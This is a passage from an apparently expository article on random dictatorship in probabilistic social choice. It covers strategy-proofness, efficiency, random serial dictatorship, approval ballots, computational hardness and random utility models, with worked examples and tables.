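Gibbard's second corollary replaces ex post efficiency with ex ante efficiency. With at least three options, the only schemes that are strategy-proof and ex ante efficient for all utilities are plain dictatorships, in which the same member always decides.

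Ex ante efficiency implies ex post efficiency, so by Sonnenschein's corollary the scheme must be a random dictatorship. Suppose more than one member has a positive weight, and let α be the weight of one of them, member k. Choose three options x, y and z and the following utilities:

| | x | y | z | Any other option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member k | 1 | between α and 1 | 0 | below 0 |
| Everyone else | 0 | between 1 − α and 1 | 1 | below 0 |

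The scheme selects x with probability α and z with probability 1 − α. This lottery is worth α to k and 1 − α to each of the others. Choosing y for certain is worth more to everyone, so the lottery is not ex ante efficient. Therefore, only one member can have a positive weight.

Zeckhauser had proved a related theorem in 1973, though neither theorem implies the other. Zeckhauser's covers ballots of any kind, not just rankings, but it excludes more outcomes as dictatorial. With two voters, for example, it excludes every outcome that is one voter's first choice and the other's last.

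Gibbard's third corollary is the older theorem on voting without chance. If a scheme never uses chance, every part of the mixture must select the same option as the scheme does, so the scheme is unilateral or duple. If it is unilateral, it depends on only one member's ballot, and strategy-proofness requires it to select that member's favourite among the options that can win.

### Tolerating a little inefficiency

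Brandt, Lederer and Romen (2022), in *Relaxed Notions of Condorcet-Consistency and Efficiency for Strategyproof Social Decision Schemes*, showed that accepting a one in a million chance of a dominated option does not allow a group a much better scheme. They measure how close a strategy-proof scheme is to random dictatorship by γ (gamma), the largest share that random dictatorship can have when the scheme is written as a mixture of it and another strategy-proof scheme. This share is the sum, over all members, of the smallest probability that moves when that member switches their top two options. In Gibbard's coin-toss example with five members, each contributes 1/10, so γ is 1/2.

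If γ is 0 and there are at least three options, then under some profile a dominated option has a probability of at least 1/m, where m is the number of options. The group would do no worse by this measure if it ignored the ballots and picked an option uniformly at random. So if no dominated option may have a probability above β (beta), random dictatorship must have a share of at least 1 − mβ. With ten options, that share is at least 90 per cent for a limit of one per cent, and at least 99.999 per cent for a limit of one in a million.

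Another reason to depart from random dictatorship is that it can give a Condorcet winner no chance, for instance when everybody ranks the same compromise second. But no strategy-proof scheme for three members and three options can always select the Condorcet winner. On Condorcet's circle, some option, say a, has a positive probability. If the first member, who ranks the options a, b, c, switches b and c, then c becomes the Condorcet winner and must win for certain, which reduces the probability of a to zero. But under a strategy-proof scheme, switching b and c cannot change the probability of a. The same argument works if the option is b or c, because renaming the options leaves the circle intact.

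When at least three members choose among m options, no strategy-proof scheme can guarantee a Condorcet winner a probability of more than 2/m. The random-pair scheme, with a fair coin for tied votes, reaches this limit because it draws the Condorcet winner with probability 2/m, and the Condorcet winner then always wins the vote. Brandt and colleagues proved that, with at least three options, no other anonymous and neutral strategy-proof scheme reaches it.

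Their proof relies on a theorem that Salvador Barberà published in 1979. He showed that every strategy-proof scheme that is anonymous and neutral is a mixture of two kinds of scheme:

- In a *point voting* scheme, each place on a ballot is worth a fixed amount of probability, and higher places are worth at least as much as lower ones. Zeckhauser's drum with extra ballots works like this, and uniform random dictatorship is the special case in which only first places count.
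- In a *supporting size* scheme, an option receives some probability from each comparison with another option, depending on how many members prefer it. The random-pair scheme is an example.

A supporting size scheme cannot give an option a probability above 2/m, because each of the option's m − 1 comparisons adds at most 2/[m(m − 1)]. For point voting schemes, Brandt and colleagues construct profiles in which at least half of the options could each become the Condorcet winner if the members reordered only the other options. This reordering does not change the option's score, so each of these options must already have the probability guaranteed to a Condorcet winner. Since the probabilities can't add up to more than one, that guarantee can't exceed 2/m either.

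The following table compares five schemes for 101 members and ten options.

| Scheme | Least a Condorcet winner can get | Most a dominated option can get | Share of random dictatorship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform random dictatorship | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Pick an option at random | 10% | 10% | 0% |
| Draw a pair; the majority decides | 20% | 17.8% | 0% |
| Draw a pair; one random member decides | 10.1% | 17.8% | 2.2% |
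| Coin toss between random dictatorship and the random-pair scheme | 10% | 8.9% | 50% |

With at least four options and five members, a strategy-proof scheme that guarantees a Condorcet winner a probability of α must sometimes give a dominated option a probability of at least α(m − 2)/(m − 1), where m is the number of options. For ten options, that is eight ninths of α. The only anonymous and neutral schemes that achieve this minimum are mixtures of uniform random dictatorship and the random-pair scheme. Gibbard's third example is therefore one of the best compromises between majority rule and efficiency available to a group that insists on complete strategy-proofness, although he called it unattractive, like his other two.

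### Honesty for some voters only

Jean-Pierre Benoît showed in 2002 that a completely strategy-proof rule cannot even guarantee that an option wins when all members but one rank it first. Lederer therefore requires only that voters whose utilities lie in a chosen set gain nothing by lying.

One of his schemes selects an option for certain if all but at most k of the n members rank it first, and otherwise uses uniform random dictatorship. Suppose there are 100 members and k is 10. If 89 members rank x first, 10 rank z first and one ranks y first, x second and z last, honest ballots give x an 89 per cent chance, z 10 per cent and y 1 per cent. If the member who prefers y ranks x first instead, x has 90 votes and wins for certain. That member gives up a 1 per cent chance of y but avoids a 10 per cent chance of z. Honesty is best for them only if the gap in value between y and x is at least ten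 times the gap between x and z, which means that x is worth at most 1/11 on a scale from 0 for z to 1 for y.

The required gap grows with k. Another of Lederer's schemes selects an option if more than half of the members rank it first, and otherwise draws with equal probability from all options that somebody ranks first. With three options, nobody gains by lying if each member values their second choice at no more than the average of their first and last choices. The condition becomes stricter with more options. Lederer proved that these conditions are close to the weakest possible for schemes that depend only on how many members put each option in each place.

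With four or more options and most group sizes from five up, no scheme can always select the Condorcet winner and leave members nothing to gain by misreporting their rankings. This is true even if the scheme only has to work for one fixed pattern of utilities by rank, such as 3, 2, 1, 0 from best to worst. With three options there is one exception, when the second choice is worth exactly halfway between the first and the third. The group can then select the Condorcet winner if there is one and otherwise draw one of the three options with equal probability. A member values this draw exactly as much as their second choice, so they gain nothing by turning a cycle into a victory for that choice.

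Voters who are almost indifferent between their top two options, but care much more about avoiding their third, are the biggest obstacle. If the group includes them, no ex post efficient scheme that keeps them honest can guarantee an option a probability much higher than the share of voters who rank it first. Lederer also notes that the random dictatorship theorem holds even if honesty is required only of voters who care almost only about their favourite and voters who are nearly indifferent between their top two but strongly prefer both to everything else. Both kinds of voter are familiar, so a planner can't dismiss the theorem as a product of strange utilities. She can avoid its conclusion only if she has good reason to think that one kind is absent.

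### Lotteries over shortlists

A group may choose a shortlist first and a single option later, as a hiring committee might. Karmokar, Kumar and Sadhukhan (2026), in *Strategy-Proof Probabilistic Social Choice Correspondences Under Conditional Expected Utility*, studied unanimous and strategy-proof schemes that assign probabilities to shortlists. Each member judges a shortlist by its expected utility, given their beliefs about how likely each option on it is to win later.

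If members may hold any beliefs about each shortlisted option's chance of winning, only random dictatorship is possible, and every shortlist contains a single option. If all members believe that every option on a shortlist is equally likely to win, the group can also draw two members and shortlist both their favourites. Karmokar and colleagues call this a *random bi-dictatorship*.

Whether a voter does best by naming her favourite can depend on which shortlisted option she thinks will win. Suppose the draw picks Ann and Bob, and Bob names his favourite, b. Ann values a at 1, c at 0.9 and b at 0. If she thinks the two options on any shortlist are equally likely to win, a shortlist of a and b is worth 0.5 to her and one of c and b is worth 0.45, so she names a. If she instead thinks b is three times as likely to win as a, and c twice as likely to win as b, the first shortlist is worth only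 0.25 to her and the second is worth 0.6, so she does better by pretending that c is her favourite.

Even where random bi-dictatorship works, settling every shortlist of two with a fair coin gives the same final probabilities as a weighted random dictatorship, because each member of the pair gets their way half the time. With at least four options, random bi-dictatorships are the only schemes that meet the requirements under equal chances. With exactly three options and at least four members, other schemes also meet them, including some that are not mixtures of strategy-proof schemes that don't use chance.

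### Is the theorem bad news?

Gibbard saw his theorem as a negative result. He judged every mixture of unilateral and duple schemes to be "grossly defective as a way of making community decisions", and wrote that the force of the theorem lies in this judgement. Lederer also reads the result as negative, because strategy-proof schemes are either unfair or leave much to chance.

Barberà took a more favourable view. His own theorem shows that scoring rules and majority comparisons, two of the main ideas in voting theory, both have strategy-proof versions that use chance. Brandt and colleagues stress that uniform random dictatorship is much fairer than the permanent dictator of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem. Economists use versions of uniform random dictatorship to allocate private goods.

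The favourable reading is right that a mixture need not share the faults of its parts. Uniform random dictatorship treats members equally although each of its parts uses only one member's ballot, and the random-pair scheme treats options equally although each of its parts excludes all but two. Gibbard's verdict is more convincing as an objection to the amount of chance. Benoît's result means that, with three or more options, no strategy-proof scheme can guarantee victory to every option that 99 of 100 members rank first, so random dictatorship is not the only scheme that lets one member thwart the other 99. Whether that is a gross defect depends on the stakes and on how much the group would otherwise lose through dishonest voting.

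## Extending the rule to people who are indifferent

So far, every member has had a single favourite. Aziz, Brandt and Brill (2013) point out in *The Computational Complexity of Random Serial Dictatorship* that random dictatorship doesn't determine an outcome if the draw picks someone with several equal favourites. Such ties are unavoidable in some decisions. Suppose the options are all the ways of giving five students one room each. A student who cares only about their own room is indifferent between the 24 allocations that give them the room they like best.

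If the person drawn has several favourites, choosing among them at random can select a dominated option. When rankings may contain ties, one option dominates another if everyone likes it at least as much and someone likes it more. Suppose Ann likes a and b equally and prefers both to c, while Bob ranks the options b, c, a. Here b dominates a, because Ann is indifferent between them and Bob prefers b. If the group draws Ann half the time and then tosses a coin between her favourites, it chooses a with probability 1/4. The result is not ex post efficient, even though b is a favourite of both people.

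### Letting the next person break the tie

The standard extension is *random serial dictatorship*, also known as random priority. The group puts its members in a random order, with all orders equally likely. The first member keeps their favourite options and discards the rest. The second keeps the options they like best among those that remain, and so on down the order. If several options are left at the end, all members are indifferent between them, and the group picks one at random with equal probability.

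If Ann comes first, she keeps a and b, and Bob then chooses b. If Bob comes first, he chooses b, so b is certain to win. When everyone has a single favourite, the first member leaves just one option, so the rule is the same as uniform random dictatorship. In *Maximal Recursive Rule*, Aziz finds a partial version of the idea in Gibbard's 1977 paper, where a "henchman" chooses among the dictator's favourites.

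The serial rule is ex post efficient because no order of choosers can lead to a dominated option. Suppose y dominates x. Everyone likes y at least as much as x, so anyone who keeps x also keeps y. At least one person strictly prefers y, and that person discards x on their turn if it is still available.

It is also strategy-proof in Gibbard's sense. A member's ballot affects neither the order nor the options that earlier members leave. An honest member always gets one of the best of these options, since later members can only choose among the ones this member keeps. Honesty is therefore best in every order, so it is also best when the group draws the order at random.

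When the group is allocating objects, people draw lots for an order, and each in turn takes the best object still available. This is a well-known way to allocate housing and school places. Ben Zaquen and Holzman (2026), in *The Domain of RSD Characterization by Efficiency, Symmetry, and Strategy-Proofness*, worked out when it is the only rule that is ex post efficient, is strategy-proof, and gives people with identical rankings identical chances. Among cases with at least two people and two objects, it is the only such rule when there are two or three people, or four people and four objects. In all the others, different rules also meet these conditions, so allocation has no general counterpart to the random dictatorship theorem.

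### Four people who would all rather switch

Random dictatorship is SD-efficient when everyone has a single favourite, but the serial rule can fail to be SD-efficient when there are ties. Brandl and colleagues show this in an example with four people and four options. In the table, brackets mark options that a person likes equally.

| Person | Ranking | Result if this person comes first |
|---|---|---|
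| 1 | (a, c), b, d | a if person 2 or 3 is next, c if person 4 is next |
| 2 | (b, d), a, c | b if person 1 or 4 is next, d if person 3 is next |
| 3 | a, d, b, c | a |
| 4 | b, c, a, d | b |

Each person comes first a quarter of the time. Option a wins whenever person 3 is first and two thirds of the time when person 1 is first, so its probability is 1/4 + 1/6 = 5/12. The same calculation gives b a probability of 5/12, and c and d have 1/12 each.

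Everyone would rather have an equal chance of a and b. Switching to this lottery moves 1/12 of the probability from c to a and another 1/12 from d to b. Person 1 doesn't care about the first move and gains from the second, while person 2 gains from the first and doesn't care about the second. For person 3, the first move replaces their worst option with their best, and the second replaces their second-best with their third-best. The gain is larger than the loss for any utilities that fit this ranking. The same is true of person 4, with the two moves swapped.

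Each order of the four people leads to an undominated option, but some lead to c and others to d. Since SD-efficiency depends only on which options can win, giving the orders unequal probabilities would not remove the inefficiency if c and d could both still win. The inefficiency is mild in this example, because removing it would gain nobody more than a twelfth of the difference in utility between their best and worst options.

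### The impossibility theorem

One could try to repair the serial rule by weakening strategy-proofness. Gibbard's form rules out any lie that benefits the liar under *some* utilities that fit the liar's true ranking. A scheme is *weakly strategy-proof* if no lie benefits the liar under *all* such utilities. This permits lies that help only people with particular strengths of preference.

With strict rankings, many schemes are weakly strategy-proof. *Weak Strategyproofness in Randomized Social Choice* (Brandt and Lederer, 2024) shows that a group can, for example, make each option's probability proportional to the tenth power of its number of first places. An option with three first places then beats one with two about 98 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent under random dictatorship. This scheme is also SD-efficient, because it draws only from members' favourites.

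A scheme extends uniform random dictatorship to rankings with ties if it gives the same lottery as random dictatorship whenever everyone has a single favourite. Brandl and colleagues proved that when there are at least four people and at least four options, no such extension can be anonymous, neutral, SD-efficient and weakly strategy-proof at once.

The proof supposes that such a scheme exists and applies it to thirteen profiles for four people. Some profiles are symmetric enough to determine the lottery on their own. In the first, the rankings are (a, c), (b, d) for person 1, (b, d), (a, c) for person 2, (a, d), b, c for person 3 and (b, c), a, d for person 4. Swapping the rankings of persons 1 and 2, the rankings of persons 3 and 4, the names a and b, and the names c and d leaves the profile unchanged. By anonymity and neutrality, a and b must therefore have equal probabilities, and so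 must c and d. If c and d had any chance of winning, moving it to a and b would benefit persons 3 and 4 and harm nobody, so by SD-efficiency the lottery must be half a and half b.

The proof then moves between profiles that differ in only one person's ballot. That person must not gain by switching from the first ballot to the second, or from the second to the first. So if we know the lottery for one profile, this limits what the lottery for the other can be. A chain of such steps leads to a profile with these rankings:

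- Person 1: c, (a, b), d
- Person 2: b, (a, c), d
- Person 3: a, d, (b, c)
- Person 4: (b, c), a, d

Here the scheme has to choose b and c with probability 1/2 each. Now suppose person 4 actually prefers b to c. Then everyone has a single favourite, so the scheme must agree with random dictatorship and choose a with probability 1/4, b with 1/2 and c with 1/4. Person 4 can pretend to be indifferent between b and c, which moves a quarter of the probability from a, their third choice, to c, their second. Person 4 gains from this lie whatever their utilities, which contradicts weak strategy-proofness.

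The result also holds with more people and more options. We can add people who are indifferent between all the options, and add options that the original four people rank below the original four options. SD-efficiency rules out the added options, which leaves the original problem.

The link to random dictatorship matters only in the last step, and later work showed that the theorem does not need it. In *Proving the Incompatibility of Efficiency and Strategyproofness via SMT Solving*, Brandl, Brandt and colleagues (2016) proved that with at least four people and four options, no decision scheme for rankings with ties is anonymous, neutral, SD-efficient and weakly strategy-proof. They translated the problem into logical and arithmetical constraints and used a computer program to show that these contradict one another. The proof covers 47 profiles, and the proof-checking program Isabelle verified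 it. Brandt and Lederer have since found a proof that covers 13 profiles in less than two pages.

There are few ways to avoid this stronger theorem's conclusion. With at most three options, the serial rule meets all four conditions. Giving up anonymity allows a serial dictatorship in one fixed order, but that is hardly an improvement. The 2016 paper left open whether the theorem still holds without neutrality.

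A group could also settle for ex post efficiency, which the serial rule satisfies, but even then it can't insist on a scheme that selects a set of options and gives each an equal chance. Brandt and Lederer showed that, with ties allowed and at least three people and three options, such a scheme can be ex post efficient and weakly strategy-proof only if the winner is always a favourite of one fixed person or of one of two fixed people. This result doesn't apply to the serial rule because its lotteries can have unequal probabilities, like the 5/12 and 1/12 above.

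### Aziz's maximal recursive rule

Aziz proposed an extension, the *maximal recursive rule*, that weakens the incentive to be honest in return for more efficiency. Each of the n members gives 1/n of the probability to whichever of their favourites is a favourite of the most people, splitting it equally if several options tie. The rule then forms the smallest sets of options that can be made by intersecting the members' lists of favourites. Each set keeps the probability its options have received, and the members divide it again in the same way, using their favourites within that set. This continues until everyone is indifferent between the options in each set.

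In the four-person example, persons 1 and 3 both have a among their favourites, while only person 1 has c, so person 1's share goes to a. Person 2's share goes to b for the same reason. The result is half a and half b, the lottery that everyone prefers to the outcome of the serial rule.

The rule is anonymous, neutral, weakly strategy-proof and ex post efficient, and it agrees with uniform random dictatorship when rankings are strict. It must therefore sometimes fail SD-efficiency, by the theorem of Brandl and colleagues. Aziz gives a profile with five options where it does, and the serial rule produces the same inefficient lottery on that profile.

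People can also sometimes gain by lying under this rule. Suppose two people rank the options a, b, c, two others like b and c equally and better than a, and a fifth ranks them c, b, a. The result is a with probability 2/5 and c with probability 3/5. If one of the first two pretends to like a and b equally, the probabilities become 1/5 for a and 2/5 each for b and c. The liar has a smaller chance of getting their favourite but also a smaller chance of getting their worst option, and is better off overall if they value b at more than halfway between c and a. Many people will have such preferences, so this weakness matters in practice if members know roughly how the others will vote.

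### When people only approve or disapprove

Ties cause less trouble in a common kind of ballot where each person approves or disapproves of each option. We can then take a person's utility to be the probability that an option they approve of wins. Everyone can compare any two lotteries, so weak strategy-proofness is the same as strategy-proofness, and SD-efficiency is the same as ex ante efficiency.

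In *Collective Choice under Dichotomous Preferences* (2003, published in a journal in 2005), Bogomolnaia, Moulin and Stong studied preferences with only two levels, where each member either approves an option or doesn't. They found that choosing the option with the most approvals, and breaking ties by a draw with equal probabilities, is efficient, strategy-proof, anonymous and neutral. Members can't gain by approving an option they dislike or leaving out one they like, because either change can only help options they don't want. So the general impossibility theorem depends on people having more than two levels of preference.

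The drawback is that a minority may get nothing. In an example from Echenique and colleagues, person 1 approves a and c, person 2 approves b and d, person 3 approves a and d, person 4 approves only a, and person 5 approves b and c. Option a has three supporters and the others have two each, so a wins for certain and persons 2 and 5 have no chance of getting an option they approve.

Bogomolnaia and colleagues showed that no efficient and strategy-proof rule can protect minorities even modestly, by guaranteeing each of n people a utility of at least 1/n. They conjectured that no such rule can guarantee everyone a positive utility. Brandt proves this in *Distribution Rules under Dichotomous Preferences* for at least four options and six people.

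A fair and efficient rule can reward lying. Suppose the first of three people approves a and b, the second only b and the third only c. A rule that makes the lowest utility as high as possible chooses b and c with probability 1/2 each. If the first person claims to approve only a, the rule gives each option a probability of 1/3, and that person's chance of getting an option they actually approve rises from 1/2 to 2/3. The lie works because the second person's ballot still secures a chance of b, while the first person's ballot now adds a chance of a. Under the serial rule, the first person already gets 2/3 by being honest and gains nothing from the same lie.

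The serial rule guarantees everyone at least 1/n, because each person comes first with that probability, so it can't be efficient as well. Aziz, Bogomolnaia and Moulin (2017), in *Fair mixing*, recommend another version of random dictatorship, the *conditional utilitarian rule*, which Conal Duddy introduced in 2015. The group draws one person and chooses, from the options that this person approves, the one with the most approvals overall, with ties broken at random. This rule is also strategy-proof. Applied to the five-person example, the three rules give these probabilities:

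| Rule | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most approved option | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Conditional utilitarian rule | 3/5 | 1/5 | 1/10 | 1/10 |
| Random serial dictatorship | 7/15 | 1/5 | 1/6 | 1/6 |

Moving equal amounts of probability from c to a and from d to b would help person 4 and harm nobody, so neither version of random dictatorship is efficient here. But the conditional utilitarian rule leaves less room for improvement. Aziz and colleagues proved that its total utility is never lower than the serial rule's, and that it is efficient whenever the serial rule is.

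In a group of 1,000 people, no lottery can give everyone more than about 3.7 times the utility they get under the conditional utilitarian rule. Under the serial rule, this factor can grow almost in proportion to the size of the group. These are worst cases, but they make the conditional utilitarian rule the better choice when people only approve or disapprove of each option.

### Knowing the odds

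A group can easily run the serial rule once by drawing an order and following it. Finding the exact probability of each outcome is much harder. The direct method goes through every possible order, and 20 people can be ordered in more than two quintillion (2 × 10¹⁸) ways. Aziz and colleagues proved in a 2013 paper that the problem is #P-complete, even when people only approve or disapprove of each option. That means it is among the hardest problems in a class that involves counting solutions. A method whose running time grew only polynomially with the size of the problem would prove that P equals NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

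Their proof for voting starts from a known hard problem, which is to count the ways to choose k sets from a list so that together they contain every element. They turn this into a vote by making each element an option and adding one more option, x. For each set, one voter approves everything except the elements of that set. Some further voters approve every element but not x. Option x wins exactly when the voters who come before the first of these further voters have eliminated every element, meaning that their sets cover all the elements. The probability of x therefore depends on how many such covers there are. Varying the number of further voters gives enough equations to work out the counts.

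In voting, it is easy to check whether an option has any chance of winning. Someone who counts the option among their best remaining ones narrows the menu to those best ones, then another such person does the same, and so on. The option can win if and only if everyone eventually gets a turn. But when objects are being allocated, Brandt, Greger and Romen (2023) report in *Towards a Characterization of Random Serial Dictatorship* that deciding whether a particular person has any chance of getting a particular object is NP-complete.

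These results matter most when a group wants to use the probabilities as budget shares, since it then needs their values and not just a winner. *Parametrized Algorithms for Random Serial Dictatorship* (Aziz and Mestre, 2014) gives methods for computing them quickly when there are few options or few types of voter. Otherwise, a group can estimate them by drawing many random orders of the voters and counting how often each option wins. With 10,000 orders, the standard error of each estimate is at most half a percentage point, which is accurate enough for most budgets. The maximal recursive and conditional utilitarian rules avoid this difficulty because their exact probabilities can be computed in polynomial time.

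## When random choices count as rational

So far, the group has chosen only once, from a single menu, but economists usually judge whether a chooser is rational by comparing choices from different menus. *Irrational Random Utility Models* (Caliari and Petri, 2024) retells a story from a 1957 book by Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa. A diner picks chicken when the only other dish is steak, but picks steak when the menu also includes frogs' legs, which the diner dislikes. Unless the diner learns something about the kitchen from seeing frogs' legs on the menu, no ranking of the three dishes explains both choices. Economists can test a group that chooses by lot in a similar way, by comparing the probabilities of its choices across menus.

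### Consistency without chance

The diner violates a condition that the economist Amartya Sen called *alpha*. Under alpha, a chooser who picks x from a menu must also pick x from every smaller menu that still contains it. The diner picks steak from the three dishes, so to satisfy alpha they would have to pick steak when the only choices are steak and chicken.

Sen showed in 1971 that a chooser who picks exactly one option from each menu satisfies alpha exactly when a ranking explains all their choices. Someone who follows a ranking clearly satisfies alpha. For the converse, we rank x above y if the chooser picks x from the menu {x, y}. Three options cannot form a cycle in this ranking, because by alpha the one chosen from all three is also chosen over each of the others in a pair. By the same argument, the option chosen from any larger menu is the highest-ranked one on it.

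Majority voting fails this test on Condorcet's circle, where three members rank the options a, b, c; b, c, a; and c, a, b. If the group picks a from the full menu, alpha requires it to pick a from {a, c}, but two of the three members prefer c. Picking b or c causes the same problem. *Set-Rationalizable Choice and Self-Stability* (2009) lists this kind of consistency, choice according to a transitive preference, as one of the four requirements that Arrow's theorem shows are incompatible. Weaker consistency requirements, such as the absence of cycles, still leave power arbitrarily distributed.

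### From choices to probabilities

A *random choice function* gives, for every menu M and every option x on it, the probability p(x, M) that the group chooses x from M. Block and Marschak (1959), in *Random Orderings and Stochastic Theories of Response*, extended the idea of rational choice to these functions. A random choice function is *stochastically rationalizable* if there is one fixed probability distribution over rankings for which every p(x, M) equals the probability of drawing a ranking that puts x above everything else in M. Economists call this the random utility model.

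Random dictatorship meets this standard by construction. Drawing a member amounts to drawing that member's ranking, and the members' weights are the same whatever the menu. Sprumont (2025), in *Randomized collective choices based on a fractional tournament*, points out that one can also read any rationalizable random choice function as a random dictatorship, with rankings taking the place of members. On Condorcet's circle, uniform random dictatorship gives these probabilities:

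| Menu | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b and c | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| a and b | 2/3 | 1/3 | – |
| b and c | – | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| a and c | 1/3 | – | 2/3 |

When c joins a and b, the third member switches from a to c, so the probability of a falls and that of b stays the same. Members may switch to a new option, but its arrival never makes anyone switch from one old option to another. Every rationalizable random choice function therefore satisfies *regularity*, which means that adding options to a menu never raises the probability of an option already on it. If all the probabilities are 0 or 1, regularity is the same condition as alpha.

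Both conditions apply to probabilities, so the group's actual choices can still be inconsistent. Suppose Ann ranks three options a, c, b from best to worst, and Bob ranks them b, c, a. They toss a coin to decide who chooses, learn that c is no longer available, and toss again. Half the time the group's choice changes, although c was neither person's favourite. They could avoid this by using a single toss for all menus, but then the winner would make every choice.

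### Testing a list of probabilities

Suppose an observer knows the probabilities for every menu but not how the group arrived at them. With three options, regularity is enough to show that they are rationalizable. The key is to work out how likely each ranking must be. Someone who ranks the options a, b, c picks b from {b, c} but not from {a, b, c}, and nobody with a different ranking does this. So the ranking a, b, c must have the probability

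p(b, {b, c}) − p(b, {a, b, c}),

which regularity prevents from being negative. The other five rankings have similar formulas. The six probabilities add up to one, and drawing rankings with these probabilities reproduces the whole list. In the table above, the formula gives the ranking a, b, c a probability of 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3. For a, c, b, the corresponding calculation is 1/3 − 1/3 = 0, which is right because nobody holds that ranking.

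With four options, regularity is no longer enough. Suppose each option has probability 1/2 on every menu of two and 1/4 on the full menu. On {a, b, c} and {a, b, d}, let a have probability 1/2 and the other two options 1/4 each. On the other two menus of three, let every option have probability 1/3. No option's probability rises when the menu grows, so regularity holds.

But no distribution over rankings fits this list. The rankings that put a above b must have a total probability of one half, and so must the rankings that put a above both b and c. So whenever a is above b, it is also above c, and by the same argument it is above d. Option a should then win half the time on the full menu, but it wins only a quarter of the time.

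Block and Marschak found conditions that detect such cases. For an option x on a menu M, define

K(x, M) = the sum of (−1)ᵏ × p(x, N) over all menus N that contain M,

where k is the number of options that N has in addition to those in M. If the probabilities come from drawing a ranking, K(x, M) is the chance of drawing one that puts x above the rest of M but below everything outside M.

To see why, suppose M leaves out just two options, y and z. The calculation starts with the rankings that put x at the top of M, then subtracts those in which x also beats y and those in which x also beats z. Rankings in which x beats both are subtracted twice, so the calculation adds them back once. This leaves the rankings in which x tops M but loses to both y and z. With more options outside M, the alternating signs correct for the overlaps in the same way.

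The *Block-Marschak inequalities* require K(x, M) to be at least zero for every menu M and every option x on it. In the four-option example, K(a, {a, b}) = 1/2 − 1/2 − 1/2 + 1/4 = −1/4, so the list violates them.

The inequalities are necessary because K(x, M) is a probability whenever the list is rationalizable. The mathematical psychologist Jean-Claude Falmagne proved in 1978 that they are also sufficient. According to Saito's *Lecture Note on the Theory of Random Utility Models* (2019), Salvador Barberà and Prasanta Pattanaik reached the same result in economics in 1986 without knowing of Falmagne's.

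*Frame-dependent Random Utility* (2025) describes the K values as amounts flowing through a network, which suggests a way to build the distribution of rankings. The procedure fills in a ranking from the top, starting with all the options. When the options still to be placed are those in M, it chooses x next with probability proportional to K(x, M). Saito proves that the total flowing into each menu equals the total flowing out, so the chance of reaching M and then choosing x is K(x, M).

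In the finished ranking, x is the best option in M if it was chosen while all of M was still unplaced. The chance of this is the sum of K(x, N) over all menus N that contain M, which equals p(x, M). Drawing rankings this way therefore reproduces the original list.

With ten options there are 5,120 of these inequalities, and most have no obvious meaning as standards of good judgement. A group that uses random dictatorship does not need to check them, because it already has a distribution over rankings that explains its choices.

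### How proportional Borda fails

The *proportional Borda rule* is a natural alternative that fails the test. An option's Borda score on a menu is the sum of the shares of members who prefer it to each of the other options. The rule chooses each option with probability proportional to its score. A group can carry it out by randomly drawing two options from the menu and letting one randomly drawn member choose between them, so it is one of the strategy-proof schemes discussed earlier.

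In Sprumont's example, all members rank three options in the order 1, 2, 3. Option 1 beats both others, option 2 beats only option 3, and option 3 beats nothing. The rule therefore chooses option 1 with probability 2/3 and option 2 with probability 1/3. Without option 3, it would choose option 1 for certain. Adding everyone's least favorite option raises the probability of option 2 from 0 to 1/3, which violates regularity.

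Adding bad options makes this worse. With ten options and unanimous rankings, everyone's favourite wins nine of the 45 pairs, so it is chosen with probability 1/5. The random-pair scheme gives the same probabilities when everyone agrees. So a scheme can be fully strategy-proof on each menu and still be inconsistent across menus.

Sprumont has a practical reason to consider rules like Borda's. Groups often vote in secret on two options at a time, so a planner learns what share of members prefers each option to each other one, but not how many members hold each ranking. Random dictatorship needs more information. If half of a group ranks the options a, b, c and the other half c, b, a, every pairwise vote is tied. Every vote is also tied if half has Ann's ranking and half has Bob's. But random dictatorship chooses between a and c in the first case and between a and b in the second.

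A planner who knows only the pairwise shares can still produce rationalizable probabilities. For example, she can find distributions of rankings that would explain the shares and average the resulting choice probabilities. But votes about options not on the menu may then affect the result. Sprumont proved that if each option in a pair must win with probability equal to its share of the vote, it is in general impossible to satisfy regularity while using only the votes about options on the menu.

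### Two standards that random dictatorship fails

Random dictatorship can violate *weak stochastic transitivity*, which requires that if x is chosen over y and y over z, each at least half the time, then x is chosen over z at least half the time. On Condorcet's circle, the group chooses a over b and b over c with probability 2/3 each, but a over c with probability only 1/3.

Si (2026), in *Is Complexity the Problem?*, uses these numbers to show how one chooser differs from many. The numbers don't fit any single person who always has a better than even chance of picking the option with the higher utility, but they fit three equal-sized groups whose rankings form the circle, even if everyone in those groups is perfectly consistent.

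Rationalizability does limit how strong such a cycle can be. Any ranking can include at most two of the three preferences "a over b", "b over c" and "c over a", so their probabilities add up to at most 2. The circle reaches this limit, with a probability of 2/3 for each preference. Three probabilities of 0.7 would add up to 2.1, so no random dictatorship could produce them.

A group would find it hard to avoid the cycle without ignoring its members. Each pairwise vote on the circle goes two to one. If the group treats the three pairs alike and gives the majority's choice a probability above 1/2, it violates weak stochastic transitivity. A probability below 1/2 only reverses the cycle. Only a fair coin toss for every pair satisfies the condition, and that gives the majority no more weight than the minority. It therefore seems reasonable for a group to violate the condition in order to respond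 to votes.

Mixing people with different tastes can also produce choice frequencies that don't fit a single utility scale, even without a cycle. Si discusses an experiment by John Clithero in which participants chose KitKat over M&M's 84 per cent of the time and M&M's over fruit snacks 58 per cent of the time, but KitKat over fruit snacks only 61 per cent of the time. If a single utility scale determined all the probabilities, the last figure would have to be at least 84 per cent, because the utility gap between KitKat and fruit snacks would be larger than the gap between KitKat and M&M's. Si reproduces all three figures with four groups of people, each with a fixed ranking. The largest group, 58 per cent of the people, ranks KitKat first and fruit snacks last, while 39 per cent of the people rank fruit snacks first.

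The psychologist Duncan Luce proposed a condition that also restricts choices from larger menus. Under *Luce's constant-ratio axiom*, the odds of choosing x rather than y are the same on every menu that contains both. Suppose one member ranks the options a, b, b′ and another ranks them b′, b, a. When only a and b are available, uniform random dictatorship chooses each with probability 1/2, so the odds are 1 to 1. When b′ is added, the second member would choose it instead of b, so the odds of a against b become 1 to 0, which violates the axiom.

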